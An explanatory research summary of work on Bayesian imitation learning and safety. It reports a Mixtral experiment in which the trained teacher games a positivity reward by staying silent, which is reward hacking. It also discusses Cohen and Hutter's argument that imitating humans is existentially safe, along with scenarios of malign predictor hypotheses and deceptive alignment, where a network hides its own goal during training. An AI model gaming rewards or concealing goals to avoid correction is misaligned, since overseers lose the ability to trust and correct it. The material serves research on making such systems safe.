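If people only sample from the imitator, a one-in-a-million chance of the simple behaviour may be acceptable. The danger is greater when developers use the imitator as the reference model in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to keep the new model close to it. Switching to the simple behaviour then adds at most about 20 × ln 2, or 14 nats, to the KL divergence, however long the new model continues with it. The new model will switch if the extra reward outweighs the resulting penalty.

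The researchers tested part of this with the language model Mixtral. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the KL divergence from the original model over a whole conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The trained teachers often said nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The 20-nat limit was large enough for the teacher to switch to silence early in the conversation, and staying silent after that added little KL divergence.

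A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student. If they are right, the original model gave this behaviour too high a probability. But they had no measurement of the true frequency, and Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator.

They propose using the deferring imitator as the reference model instead. As long as the true demonstrator is among the kept models, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently. The researchers mention training several models and comparing them, but hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the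 same hypothesis.

The same leftover probability is useful in a guardrail, because a posterior that still assigns some probability to an unprecedented harm makes the guardrail more cautious.

### Is imitating humans safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few who had such control would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

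Low average log loss only partly supports the argument that an imitator of humans is safe. An imitator with an excess loss of 0.001 nats per run could still act in a way no human would in one run out of a thousand. Such a lapse would rarely be catastrophic, because taking over the world would require a long series of highly competent actions. But the loss alone doesn't rule out a coordinated lapse. The training data also contain no examples of what people would do if they could easily take total control, so an imitator has to extrapolate in that situation.

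Much of the paper responds to specific accounts of how a coordinated lapse could arise. In one, proposed by Paul Christiano in 2016, one of the predictor's hypotheses is that intelligent beings are producing its data and will insert a well-timed false output to serve their own interests. Until that output, this hypothesis could fit the data as well as the truth does, in which case the two would have the same log loss and only the prior could favor one over the other. Cohen and Hutter reply that the hypothesis is needlessly complicated. The beings would have to choose our world from some range of important worlds, and a model that samples directly from that range is simpler and explains the same data.

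They also consider deceptive alignment, in which part of a network has its own goal, imitates humans during training to avoid being changed, and pursues its goal later. They argue that during training this part does nothing useful except approve the output of another part, which does the imitating. A constant could replace it, so training would gradually repurpose its parameters. They say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture. The argument also relies on indirect pressure, because log loss does not penalise anything a network would do only in situations that never arise in training.
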